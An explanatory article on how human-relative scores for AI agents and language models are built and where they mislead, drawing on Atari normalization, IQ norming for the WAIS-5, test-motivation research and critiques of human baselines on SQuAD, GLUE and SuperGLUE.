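# What human-relative performance scores mean in evaluations of interactive agents

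## What a human-relative score is

A human-relative score gives an AI system's result as a fraction of, or a distance from, a result that people obtained. Researchers mostly use such scores for interactive agents, AI systems that act over many steps in a game, on a computer, in a conversation or on a road. Raw results from these settings mean little to outsiders. Few people know whether 20,000 points in the Atari game Crazy Climber is a good result, and adding those points to a Pong score makes no sense. Dividing by what people scored puts both games on one scale. The human result is called the *human baseline*, and the people who produced it are the *reference group*.

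*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team, reports that an agent carrying out people's requests in a simulated house had a success rate that was 75% of the human rate. A score like this depends as much on the people the agent is compared with as on the agent, so readers need to know several things about those people before they can use it.

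A human baseline depends on who the participants were and how many took part. Professional game testers and passers-by will give different baselines. It also depends on how hard they tried. Pay, practice and time raise human results much as better prompting raises a model's, and the effort to get the best performance out of either is called *elicitation*. The conditions also matter, including the instructions, the tools and whether participants had met the task before. In a *first-run condition*, the player has never seen the task and gets one attempt. Finally, the baseline depends on the *success criterion*, which is the rule or judge that decides whether an attempt succeeded, and on the statistic used to combine many people's results into one number.

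Published standards now cover much of how to report a human baseline. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. Developers should also explain their choice if they summarize human performance with a statistic that is neither the mean nor the one used for the model.

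### The two formulas

Let A be the agent's result, usually an average over many attempts, and let H be the human baseline. The plain ratio is

A / H

Dividing a program's score by a human's works when a player who does nothing useful scores zero, but in many games such a player scores above or below zero. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reprints the reference scores that Atari researchers share. In Crazy Climber, a program that acts at random gets 10,780.5 points and the human player gets 35,829.4, so the plain ratio puts random play at 30% of human performance. In Pong, the random program averages −20.7 and the human 14.6, so the ratio is −142%, which can't be read as a share of human performance.

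The floor-adjusted ratio deals with this by subtracting R, the score of a random or trivial player, from both results:

(A − R) / (H − R)

R, the score from random play, is the *floor*. With the floor adjustment, random play gets 0 and the human baseline gets 1. An agent with 20,000 points in Crazy Climber gets 0.56 by the plain ratio and 0.37 by the floor-adjusted one. Atari researchers call the adjusted version the human-normalized score. When random action never succeeds, R is zero and the two formulas agree. When lower is better, as with the number of actions a player needs, the plain ratio becomes H / A.

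H can be defined differently in either formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses the score of a human expert. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) allows H to be either the average human score or the best one, so a result just above 1.0 can mean that the agent did slightly better than the average human or better than the best human on record.

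### Which human?

Suppose five people try four tasks. The table below uses invented numbers to show how many actions each person needed. A dash means the person failed the task.

| Person | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 30 | 60 | – | 75% |
| Ben | 14 | 50 | – | 80 | 75% |
| Chloe | 20 | – | – | – | 25% |
| Dev | 26 | – | – | – | 25% |
| Eva | 30 | – | – | – | 25% |

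Now let an agent solve tasks 1 and 2 and fail the others, for a success rate of 50%. Its plain ratio depends on the row one picks here:

| Human statistic | "Human level" | Agent's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five people | 45% | 1.11 |
| Median person | 25% | 2.00 |
| Best single person | 75% | 0.67 |
| Tasks that at least two people solved | 50% | 1.00 |
| Tasks that at least one person solved (best of five) | 100% | 0.50 |

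The agent is twice as good as people or half as good, depending on which row of the table you use, and both results are correct. The 100% in the last row does not describe any person, since nobody in the table solved all four tasks.

Another kind of baseline is the average among only the people who succeeded. It has to measure something other than success rate, such as the number of actions, because that group's success rate is always 100%. All five people completed task 1, in an average of 20 actions. Only Ben completed task 4, and he took 80. An agent that finishes task 4 in 80 actions is therefore exactly at "human level" on a task that four of the five people could not do.

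Some of these statistics also depend on the size of the reference group. If each person independently has a 20% chance of solving a task, the expected mean is 20% however many people take part. But the chance that at least one of them solves it is 67% with five people and 89% with ten. A rule requiring at least two out of ten people to solve the task would be met 62% of the time. The best person's score also tends to rise as the group grows, and Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues warn in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) that the uncertainty around a sample maximum is hard to quantify.

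Human-relative scores on the same chart can use different human references. *VISTA* (2026) describes a *harness*, software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act, and compares its results with human references from several benchmarks. For ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, the reference is the upper-median action count among first-time players who completed the level. For GameWorld, it is one graduate student who had not seen the games before. For AI GameStore, it is the median of online participants who had two minutes per game, and for Baby Vision, it is the mean accuracy of 16 adults with degrees.

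GameWorld also includes scores from a second student, who had studied the rules and practised the controls. On the first measure tabulated in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the novice scored 64.1 and the practised player 82.6. An agent that scored 50 would therefore reach 78% of the novice's score but 61% of the practised player's. Changing the human baseline can affect a score far more than this. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) replaced the usual Atari baseline with human world records, and the median score of an agent named Rainbow fell from about 200% to 4.2%.

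### How uncertain the ratio is

In another invented case, an agent succeeds in 140 of 200 attempts, or 70%, and people succeed in 186 of 200, or 93%. The ratio of the agent's success rate to the human rate is 0.75.

Both rates carry sampling error, and the delta method, a standard approximation, turns those errors into an error for the ratio. It is easiest on a logarithmic scale, because log(A/H) is the difference log A − log H, and the variances of two independent estimates add. A success rate p from n independent attempts has variance p(1 − p)/n, and its logarithm has a variance of about (1 − p)/(np). The standard error of log(A/H) is therefore about

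√[0.30 / (200 × 0.70) + 0.07 / (200 × 0.93)] ≈ 0.050

Going 1.96 standard errors either way and undoing the logarithm gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.83.

That answer is optimistic because it assumes 400 unrelated attempts. More often, ten people make twenty attempts each, some people play better than others, and some tasks are hard for everyone. Attempts that share a person or a task carry less information than the same number of unrelated attempts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the correct standard errors for three language-model tests with related questions were 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times the naive ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, so the true ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. Doubling the standard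 error in the example widens the interval to 0.62–0.92.

Testing a single human player on more tasks measures that player's skill more precisely, but no number of tasks can show how much skill varies between players.

Giving the agent and the people the same tasks can narrow the interval, as Miller shows for pairs of models, because differences in task difficulty then partly cancel out. The gain depends on both sides finding the same tasks hard, which is usually true of two language models but may not be true of a person and an agent. There could be no gain on tasks that designers chose because they are easy for people and hard for machines.

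The floor-adjusted ratio is also unstable when people barely beat random play, because H − R is then close to zero and small errors in it change the result greatly. *Ratios* (2007) explains that when the denominator is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the proper confidence limits (Fieller's, an alternative to the delta method) become unbounded. A task where this happens has no usable human-relative score.

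### Counting successes or failures

In the same 400 attempts, the agent failed 60 times (30% of its attempts) and people failed 14 times (7% of theirs), so the agent failed about 4.3 times as often. "Three quarters of human performance" and "four times the human failure rate" are both correct. The failure ratio is much less precise, with a delta-method interval of about 2.5 to 7.4, because people failed only 14 times.

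The success ratio and the failure ratio diverge further as success rates rise. If people succeed 93% of the time and an agent 86%, the agent reaches 92% of human success but fails twice as often. If the rates are 99.9% and 99%, the success ratio is 0.99 and the failure ratio is 10. The success ratio fairly describes what the agent delivers when the only consequence of a failure is a retry, but describes it poorly when each failure does damage.

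Medical researchers have debated this question since 1958, when the biostatistician Mindel Sheps asked whether to compare deaths or survivors. According to *Mindel C. Sheps* (Huitfeldt, 2022), her answer was to compare deaths when a treatment helps and survivors when an exposure harms, since a vaccine can only help people who would otherwise fall ill. This reasoning requires an effect that runs in one direction, so a polio vaccine, for example, must not give anyone polio. An agent that replaces a person will solve some tasks the person would have failed and fail some the person would have solved, so Sheps's rule does not favour either ratio here. A report that gives both rates, 70% and 93%, lets readers compute whichever ratio they need, or the difference of 23 percentage points.

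### Caps and averages

Most headline scores are averages over many tasks, and the result depends on whether averaging comes before or after dividing by the human score. Suppose people succeed at one task 90% of the time and at another 10%, while an agent succeeds 45% and 20% of the time. Averaging first gives 32.5% for the agent and 50% for people, so the agent scores 65% of the human level. Dividing first gives ratios of 0.5 and 2.0, which average to 125%.

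The average of ratios is so high because one large ratio can offset many small ones. A *cap* limits the credit an agent can earn on one task for beating the human baseline. With a cap of 1, the agent in the example gets 75%.

Capping each game's score at 100% of the human baseline can change how programs rank. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) compared six programs on 57 Atari games. MuZero had the highest uncapped mean, 5,662% of the human baseline, helped by a score of 27,469% on Beam Rider, but it did no better than random play on Venture. With the cap, its mean was 90%, the lowest of the six. The program Agent57 had a lower uncapped mean, 4,766%, but a capped mean of 100% because it beat the baseline on all 57 games.

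A cap at 1 gives the same score to an agent slightly better than people and one vastly better. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, uses a softer limit, capping the efficiency counted on any level at 1.15 times the human baseline. The paper explains that a loophole on one level could otherwise outweigh everything else. For example, if people need 20 actions for a level and an agent finds a loophole that takes 2, the uncapped ratio would be 10.

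Switching from the mean to the median only partly solves the problem. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, point out that an agent can score zero on nearly half the tasks without changing its median. They prefer the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of runs and averages the rest. They also report the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall below a target such as 1.0. Scores above the target on one task do not offset shortfalls on another.

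### Norms and criteria

Educational testing has older terms for these kinds of comparison. A *norm-referenced score* places a test-taker among a described group of people. A *criterion-referenced score* records whether the test-taker met a fixed standard, regardless of how others did. Dziuban and Vickery (1973), in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, call this "a previously established standard of performance". According to ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, the distinction goes back to a 1963 article by the psychologist Glaser, who had tested bomber-crew trainees during the Second World War with methods designed to compare them with one another. He came to doubt that such methods suited effective teaching, since ranking trainees is of little use if they have all learned the job.

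Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a norm-referenced design for evaluating AI. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions and tools. The system's score would be the percentage of those people it outperformed.

The ratio of an agent's score to the human mean does not determine what percentage of people the agent outperforms. An agent at 75% of the human mean is below everyone if all the people scored close to the mean, but may be above many of them if their scores were widely spread. In the table of five people, the agent with a 50% success rate does better than three of them, which is its norm-referenced result. If the work requires all four tasks, the agent does not meet the standard, and neither do Ana and Ben, who scored higher than the agent.

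## Intelligence tests: how a norm group is built and what effort does to scores

Publishers of intelligence tests have long experience building reference groups, because an IQ has meaning only in relation to one. An IQ of 115 is a norm-referenced score that puts the test-taker above about 84% of the group. The Wechsler scales have been the world's most popular IQ tests for more than half a century, and the current adult edition, the WAIS-5, came out in August 2024. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024) describe its reference group in *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*

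### How Pearson normed the WAIS-5

Pearson, which publishes the WAIS-5, first chose the population the scores would refer to, people aged 16 to 90 in the United States. It then drew a stratified sample, one with a planned number of people from each part of the population. Between February 2023 and January 2024 it tested 2,020 people, with 180 in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each band from 70 to 90. It matched the sample to census data for 2022 on sex, ethnicity, education and region. Pearson's *WAIS-5 “By the numbers”* (2025) lists the sample as 61.8% White, 15.4% Hispanic, 12.2% African American and 5.4% Asian.

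Stratifying makes the sample resemble the country only on those five variables. Everyone in the sample agreed to take a long test given by a stranger, and they may differ from people who declined in ways that census data cannot correct.

A trained examiner then tests one person at a time, using the same instructions, question order and time limits for everybody. The IQ is calculated from seven subtests, including Vocabulary, Block Design and Matrix Reasoning, which together take about 45 minutes. Later test-takers must work under the same conditions as the norm group, because a difference in conditions could otherwise cause a difference in scores.

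The last step turns raw points into an IQ. The examiner looks up the test-taker's points in a table for their age band, which Pearson built so that each band has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If someone's total beats a proportion P of their age band, their IQ is roughly

100 + 15 × Φ⁻¹(P)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations above the mean of a normal curve. Beating half the band gives 100, and beating 98% of it gives 131.

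The size of the sample limits what can be concluded from such a score. Winter and colleagues report a reliability of 0.97 for the WAIS-5 IQ, which implies a standard error of 15 × √(1 − 0.97), or 2.6 points, for one person's score. The norm also has error. If an age band of 180 people is taken alone, its average has a standard error of about 15/√180, or 1.1 points. The extremes are much less certain, since the top 1% of the band is about two people.

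The age group used for comparison can change a person's score substantially. Winter, Dale and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, scored all the adults in the WAIS-5 sample on the table for ages 25 to 34, after adjusting for education. Average processing speed was highest at ages 20 to 24 and had fallen by more than 15 points by the mid-sixties, while verbal comprehension peaked at 45 to 54. A 67-year-old of average speed for their age would therefore score 100 for processing speed on their own age group's table, but far lower on the young adults' table for the same performance.

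Norms are also specific to a country. Until a Canadian edition appears, Pearson advises Canadian examiners to use the American version only for training or where they judge American norms clinically appropriate.

According to the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American professional associations publish jointly, a test's norms should refer to clearly described populations. These should include the people with whom users will ordinarily want to compare their own test-takers. The report of a norming study should specify the population, the sampling procedure, the participation rate, any weighting and the dates of testing. The publisher must renew the norms often enough to keep scores accurate for as long as it sells the test.

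### Why norms expire

Publishers now replace norms every 10 to 15 years, mainly because of the Flynn effect, the rise in average test performance over the twentieth century that the researcher James Flynn documented. The usual figure for the United States is 3 IQ points a decade, though one meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies) found 2.31. Some countries gained 7 or 8 points a decade. As people improve, a raw score that was once average for adults becomes below average, but the old table still converts it to 100, so old norms inflate scores.

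The rise may be slowing. To link the new test to its predecessor, Pearson gave both to 186 people about four weeks apart. Some took the old test first and others the new one, so that gains from practice would roughly cancel out. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman calculate that scores against the old norms had risen by only 1.2 points a decade. They got the same figure from a second comparison, in which 98 sixteen-year-olds took both the children's test and the adult one. Both samples are small, and the pandemic came between the old norms and the new.

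The size of the correction can matter in American death penalty cases. In 2002 the Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disability, a diagnosis that usually involves an IQ of about 70 or below and difficulties in daily life. Professional guidelines call for subtracting 0.3 points from a score for every year since the norms were collected. Suppose a defendant scores 73 on a test with norms collected 15 years earlier. The standard correction lowers the score to 68.5, but a correction of 1.2 points a decade lowers it only to 71.2, which is still above 70.

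Any single rate may be wrong for such a defendant. Winter and colleagues cite a study of more than 10,000 adolescents (Platt et al., 2019) in which scores rose by 3.5 points a decade among those with IQs above 130 and fell by 4.9 among those below 70.

### Does paying people raise their scores?

A norm group usually takes a test with nothing at stake, while a job applicant may have a great deal at stake. If people try less hard when the result doesn't matter to them, the norms come out too low and the applicant's score too high. In the same way, an AI system's score relative to a human baseline comes out too high if the people in the baseline had little reason to try.

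For more than a decade, *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues, 2011) was the standard evidence on how effort affects scores. It pooled experiments, published between 1936 and 1994, in which researchers randomly chose some participants to receive money, tokens or sweets for doing well on an intelligence test. Across 46 samples and 2,008 people, rewards raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations, or 9.6 IQ points. The gain was 0.94 standard deviations in samples with below-average IQs and 0.26 in the others. Large rewards appeared to raise scores by 1.63 standard deviations, and small ones by 0.16.

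The largest contribution to that result came from an unsound 1978 paper by the psychologist Stephen Breuning and a co-author, which reported that prizes such as record albums and portable radios raised the IQ scores of pupils in special-education classes. A federal inquiry found in 1987 that Breuning had fabricated results in other work, according to Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025). The journal eventually retracted the 1978 paper, citing concerns about the integrity of its data.

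Warne, who had asked for that retraction, writes in *The Impact of Motivation on IQ* (2025) that the paper supplied almost a quarter of the meta-analysis's data. Duckworth and her co-authors reran their analysis without it, and the effect fell to 0.47 standard deviations, which was still statistically significant. But all four of their tests now indicated publication bias, the tendency of journals to print strong results and leave out weak ones, whereas only one had before. When they corrected for this bias, the estimate dropped to 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points, and its confidence interval included zero. They retracted the meta-analysis in May 2025.

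The results for low scorers and large rewards are also in doubt. Breuning's pupils were in special education, so his data probably had the most effect on the results for the below-average group, which had shown the biggest gains.

Newer experiments also find small effects. Bates and Gignac (2022) ran three randomized experiments that offered adults money for better scores, and none individually found a statistically significant effect. Bates (2025), in *Is Trying Harder Enough?*, gives their combined estimate as 0.17 standard deviations, or about 2.5 IQ points, and reports no sign that larger payments had a larger effect. Warne considers this the best evidence available. He is chief scientist at a company that sells an online IQ test, for which low motivation among test-takers would be a problem. However, the estimate is close to the one Duckworth and her colleagues reached after their corrections.

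Effort could have a large effect on scores even when pay has a small one, if the pay hardly changed how hard people tried. In *A moderate financial incentive can increase effort*, 99 adults took a set of intelligence tests with and without pay. They reported trying harder when paid, but their scores did not reliably improve.

Bates tried to measure how effort itself affects test scores. People who have just done well on a test tend to report having tried hard, so he asked participants about their effort before the test as well as after it. In his first study, of 393 adults, scores correlated at 0.24 with the ratings given afterward but at only 0.03 with those given beforehand.

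He then had 500 adults take two short paper-folding tests and offered a random half of them £2 if they improved on the second. He estimated the effect of effort on scores by dividing the offer's effect on scores by its effect on effort, a method economists call instrumental variables. The offer raised intended effort by 0.18 standard deviations, but each standard deviation of effort added only 0.04 to the score. A repeat with 1,237 people and a different effort questionnaire gave an estimate of 0.27, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.62.

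Bates's second experiment is too imprecise to support his conclusion that trying harder does not raise cognitive scores at all. Its upper limit would correspond to about 9 IQ points for each standard deviation of effort, and its central estimate is above 0.2, the limit he had registered in advance for a small effect.

Effort seems to matter more in comparisons between populations. Gneezy and colleagues (*Measuring Success in Education*, 2019) gave high-school pupils in the United States and Shanghai a 25-question mathematics test. Just before starting, some pupils learned that they had $25, or the equivalent in Chinese currency, and would lose a dollar for every question they got wrong or left blank. They had no time to study, so the money could affect only their effort during the test. Scores rose in the United States but not in Shanghai. Gneezy and colleagues estimated that the American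 gain would lift the United States from 36th to 19th in an international mathematics ranking.

Duckworth and colleagues cite a related analysis of a 1995 study of half a million pupils in 41 countries. The share of optional background questions that pupils answered accounted for 53% of the variation in mathematics results between countries, but only 7% of the variation between pupils in the same classroom. This is a correlation, and how many questions pupils answered may reflect schooling as well as persistence.

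The original claim that paying test-takers raises IQ scores by nearly ten points has not held up. Small payments to adult volunteers on short tests raise scores by two or three points at most on average, and possibly not at all. Researchers do not know what effect large rewards have, or how much pay helps children and low scorers.

These experiments are even weaker evidence about the tasks in agent evaluations. Each of Bates's paper-folding tests had a three-minute limit, which left little time to give up. A person who has spent an hour on an unfamiliar game or broken software can stop trying. Bates accepts that effort matters for work that depends on persistence over time, and much of what interactive agents do depends on it.

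### Norms for AI systems

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply the IQ model to AI most directly. Their proposed sample of adults, described above, would take tests of ten mental faculties, including attention, memory, reasoning and social cognition. An AI system would then receive a profile of ten positions in the human distribution instead of one overall score. A system that scored below the human median on one faculty would count as having a significant weakness, however high it scored on the other nine.

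Pearson's sample included people at every level of education, in census proportions, while Burnell and colleagues would leave out adults who did not finish upper secondary school. They argue that practical situations call for knowledge that people usually develop through formal education. Because education correlates with test scores, this restriction probably raises the human baseline, so a system would rank at a lower percentile than it would among all adults.

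It is also harder to test people and AI systems under identical conditions. Examiners normally keep calculators and computers away from people taking a test, whereas an AI system often has search, code execution and other tools built in. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools. They concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the harness around it, much as a person would seem more intelligent with a calculator.

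Their protocol calls for a large sample but does not specify its size, the participants' pay or when to renew the norms. A norming study for the WAIS takes a year and 2,020 people, and a new set of tasks for AI systems would need its own study.

Borrowing human results from earlier studies is much cheaper. Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CogArena*, built browser versions of ten psychology experiments and had AI agents complete them as online participants would. They score an agent's accuracy with the same arithmetic as an IQ:

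score = Φ((x − μ) / σ)

Here x is the agent's result, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the human results. An agent that matches the average participant scores 0.5, and one a standard deviation better scores 0.84. Four inexpensive models averaged 0.345 in the sessions with enough data to analyse, and a program that pressed random keys scored 0.159.

No human participants had completed these versions of the tasks. Of the 31 human accuracy values, Fernandez and colleagues computed 24 from data that the original researchers had released, derived three from published statistics, and set the other four themselves. The human groups ranged from 29 people for a memory task to 220 for a reward-search task.

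Fernandez and colleagues also list how each task departs from its source, sometimes widely. In the original picture-memory experiment, people saw two photographs and chose the one they had seen before. CogArena shows one computer-generated shape at a time and asks whether it is old or new. Fernandez and colleagues had to convert the published results from one format to the other, and they think the shapes are easier to tell apart than the photographs were. Agents therefore probably look better on this task than they would if compared with people who took the same version.

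Another task puts the agents at a disadvantage. People judge which way a cloud of moving dots drifts, but the agents received one still screenshot per step, which shows no motion. The researchers switched off response deadlines for the agents because a slow model would otherwise have missed trials.

If an IQ examiner changed the questions and removed the time limit but still used the old conversion table, the resulting score would have no clear meaning. Fernandez and colleagues are careful about this, describing the accuracy score as a normalization against the source studies and making no claim about how agents compare with people on CogArena itself. They put more trust in a separate measure, which tests only whether an agent's results show effects in the same direction as people's, such as remembering the start of a list better than the middle. A change in the task is less likely to reverse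 an effect than to change its size. Their first priority for the next release is to recruit people to take the tasks on the platform.

### When the agent would replace a specialist

Even a perfect population norm can mislead when an agent is being considered for a specialist's job. On a hypothetical skill test, adults average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, and trained specialists average 130 with a standard deviation of 8. An agent that scores 124 beats about 95% of adults but only about 23% of specialists. An employer choosing between the agent and a specialist needs the second figure, which can't be calculated from the first without separate data on specialists.

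Enlarging the general sample does not help much. If one adult in 500 practises the occupation, a representative sample of 1,000 contains about two practitioners. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability, and they would want further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. They also consider it essential to test a system on the actual workflow before deploying it in a particular setting. Their profile measures general cognitive ability, and they do not offer it as a hiring test.

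The testing Standards require norms to include the people with whom users want to compare a test-taker. For a decision about replacing specialists, those people are working specialists with their usual tools and time. The population norm fits better when the agent would do something that ordinary adults now do for themselves, such as filling in a form or planning a journey.

A norm group of specialists is expensive to recruit, though, and usually small. With ten specialists in the invented example, the standard error of their average is 8/√10, or about 2.5 points, and the agent is only 6 points below that average. The agent's rank among specialists also doesn't establish that its work is good enough. Establishing that requires a criterion-referenced score.

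## Language benchmarks: crowd workers as the human level

In the late 2010s, researchers compared language models on shared sets of questions called benchmarks, and many of the public leaderboards included a human score. Models passed the human scores on three popular benchmarks, SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE, between 2018 and 2021, which led to claims of "superhuman" language understanding.

The human scores came from crowd workers, who do small paid jobs online. They were not chosen to represent a wider population, unlike the people Pearson tests to set the norms for an IQ test.

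### SQuAD: one worker scored against the others

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, has over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a stretch of text from the paragraph. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid workers $9 an hour to mark the shortest stretch that answered each question, at a suggested pace of five questions in two minutes. Every test question had at least three answers from different workers. The researchers treated the second answer as the "human" response and the others as the answer key.

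By this method, people matched the key exactly on 77.0% of test questions and scored 86.8% on F1, which gives credit for overlapping words. Suppose a worker marks "monsoon trough" and the key has "movement of the monsoon trough". The exact-match score is zero. All of the worker's words are in the key, and they make up half of the key's four words, since articles don't count. F1 is the harmonic mean of those two shares, 1 and 0.5, which is 0.67.

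Most of the mismatches behind the 23% human "error" were disagreements about where an answer begins and ends. A model could learn from nearly 88,000 training questions where workers usually set those boundaries.

*NewsQA* (2016), using a different method, reports a human F1 of 80.7% on SQuAD, much lower than the 90.5% that SQuAD's creators had found on their development questions. The best published model at the time scored 77.8%, which was 86% of the original human score and 96% of the *NewsQA* one.

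By mid-2018 models had passed the human exact-match score. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (*Know What You Don't Know*, 2018) introduced a harder version, SQuAD 2.0, which added more than 50,000 questions that the accompanying paragraph does not answer. They acknowledged that scoring a single worker had probably underestimated human performance. This time they paid workers $10.50 an hour, collected an average of 4.8 answers per question, and took the majority answer as the human response. The human F1 score was 89.5%.

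A human baseline scored by majority vote measures the accuracy of a group, which is probably higher than that of a typical member working alone. If five people each have an independent 80% chance of getting a true-or-false question right, their majority is right 94% of the time. Real workers gain less from voting because many of them get the same ambiguous questions wrong.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE: twenty examples and a vote

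GLUE combined nine tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions mean the same thing. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) measured human performance on all nine with the same procedure. Workers first practised on 20 examples and had to get 65% right, a threshold meant only to encourage reasonable effort. The practice round could not screen out weak workers, because they could see the correct labels and change their answers. Workers earned an average of $7.60 an hour for practice and $17 an hour for the main task. Five workers labelled each of up to 500 test items per task, and the majority label counted as the human answer.

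People averaged 87.1, against 80.5 for BERT, a language model from Google, and 83.9 for the best model at the time. People were ahead on six of the nine tasks. They trailed the best model by the most, 13 points of F1, on pairs of questions from the website Quora. Nangia and Bowman could not write short instructions that matched the supplied labels for this task, while the models had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs. With only 500 training pairs, BERT's F1 fell from 72.1 to 51.2, below the workers' 59.5.

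On only the items where all five workers agreed, the human average rose to 93.7 and BERT's to 83.5, widening the gap from 6.6 points to 10.2. Vague instructions probably explain part of the change, but choosing items by human agreement also favours people.

The human score also depended on who took the test. On the grammar task, the crowd scored 66.4, while five linguistics doctoral students in an earlier study had scored 71.3 under the same majority rule. The best model, at 65.4, was one point behind the crowd and almost six behind the linguists.

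Nangia and Bowman took their model scores on 24 May 2019. By early July a new model had reached 88.4, above the human average. In response, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun et al., 2019) introduced a harder benchmark of eight main tasks and two diagnostic ones. The paper takes human scores for four tasks from earlier papers and reports new measurements for the other six. Workers practised on up to 30 examples, and only workers who scored at or above the median went on to the main task. Five workers then answered each item, usually with 100 items per task. Each worker earned about $23.75 an hour.

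The human average on SuperGLUE was 89.8, nearly 20 points above the best BERT-based model. Part of that gap arose because Wang and colleagues dropped candidate tasks on which BERT beat their crowd workers or came close. On one dropped paraphrase task, BERT scored 91.9% and people scored 84%.

Less than two years later, Microsoft's DeBERTa led the table with 90.3. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that DeBERTa scored above humans on average but not on every task.

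### The case against "superhuman"

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined how these human scores were obtained. By then, the leading models outscored people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks. The table shows six of the ten tasks, with the best result among the top five models.

| Task | People | Best model | Test items people answered | Workers' hourly pay |
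|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 89.0 | 92.4 | 100 of 3,245 | $23.75 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100 of 500 | $23.75 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 93.6 | 96.0 | 500 of 3,000 | $17 |
| ReCoRD (news articles) | 91.7 | 96.4 | all 10,000 | $3.60 |
| MultiRC (multi-sentence reading) | 81.8 | 89.6 | all 166 | not reported |
| WiC (word meanings) | 80.0 | 77.7 | 300 of 1,400 | not reported |

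Some of the official answers are wrong. In BoolQ, the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is yes, even though the accompanying passage says shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. In a MultiRC item about what changes an object's motion, "Mass of the object" counts as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect. A careful reader loses points on such items, while a model trained on similar data may learn the labellers' habits.

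Declerck and colleagues also gave six WiC items to 25 people at a conference in Copenhagen. Participants decided whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, for example "fall" in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces". The majority disagreed with the official answer on three of the six items. Six items are too few to estimate the benchmark's error rate, and the paper gives examples of errors but doesn't report how common they are.

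People and models also answered different items on seven of the ten tasks. If researchers draw the items at random, this adds noise to the human score but does not bias it. With 100 items, a score of 89% has a 95% interval of roughly 83% to 95%, so the best model's 92.4% on BoolQ does not establish that it beat even these workers. The human score for WiC is an average of individuals' scores, while most of the others come from majority votes.

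Low pay is a weaker objection. Declerck and colleagues suggest that pay of $3.60 an hour may help explain why people scored lower than models on ReCoRD. Nobody tested this by varying the pay, and the experiments on paid intelligence tests described earlier found that pay had small effects. Unreported pay is still a problem because readers cannot tell whether the workers had much reason to try.

The last objection is that models can score well by using patterns in the data. In CommitmentBank, a SuperGLUE task, a statement is usually true if it appears word for word in the passage, and usually false if a phrase like "I don't think" precedes it. A model can use that pattern without following the conversation. Declerck and colleagues add that the pattern misleads people, because not believing something does not make it false. But Wang and colleagues had asked their workers how certain the speaker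 was, and under that instruction "false" is often a reasonable answer.

Such regularities can greatly affect scores. On another benchmark, WebQuestions, the model BART correctly answered 76% of the questions that appeared in its training data, but under 2% of those for which neither the question nor the answer appeared there.

Declerck and colleagues found no real evidence of superhuman language ability. They also said their criticisms did not prove that people were still better, because nobody had yet compared people and models under fair conditions.

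### What would make the comparison fair

Psychologists have long compared minds that cannot take the same test in the same way, such as those of infants and adults. They distinguish *competence*, what a system knows or can do, from *performance*, what it does on a given occasion. For example, a baby who drops a toy may understand gravity but lack motor control. Firestone applies this distinction to comparisons between humans and machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He proposes giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each.

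In one of his examples, people see only meaningless patterns in images that a vision model confidently labels "crossword puzzle". The model had to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people could describe the images however they liked. When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from a short list of labels too, people agreed with the model more often than chance. Some of the apparent difference in perception came from the response format.

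Crowd workers faced a similar constraint when they had to mark an ambiguous item true or false, so their score understates how well they understood the text. This matters a great deal for a claim about understanding, but less for deciding whether a model can take over the labelling job, because the employer pays for performance.

Researchers can also set the human level too high by scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation." An ideal reader who never gets bored or misreads a sentence would be as misleading a baseline as a rushed worker.

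*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) turns these concerns into a procedure. Researchers should first work out which human and machine abilities could distort the result, then match the test items given to humans and machines. They should test people by the normal standards of psychology, with a pilot study, attention checks, enough participants and a measure of how much people vary, which the GLUE and SuperGLUE papers did not report.

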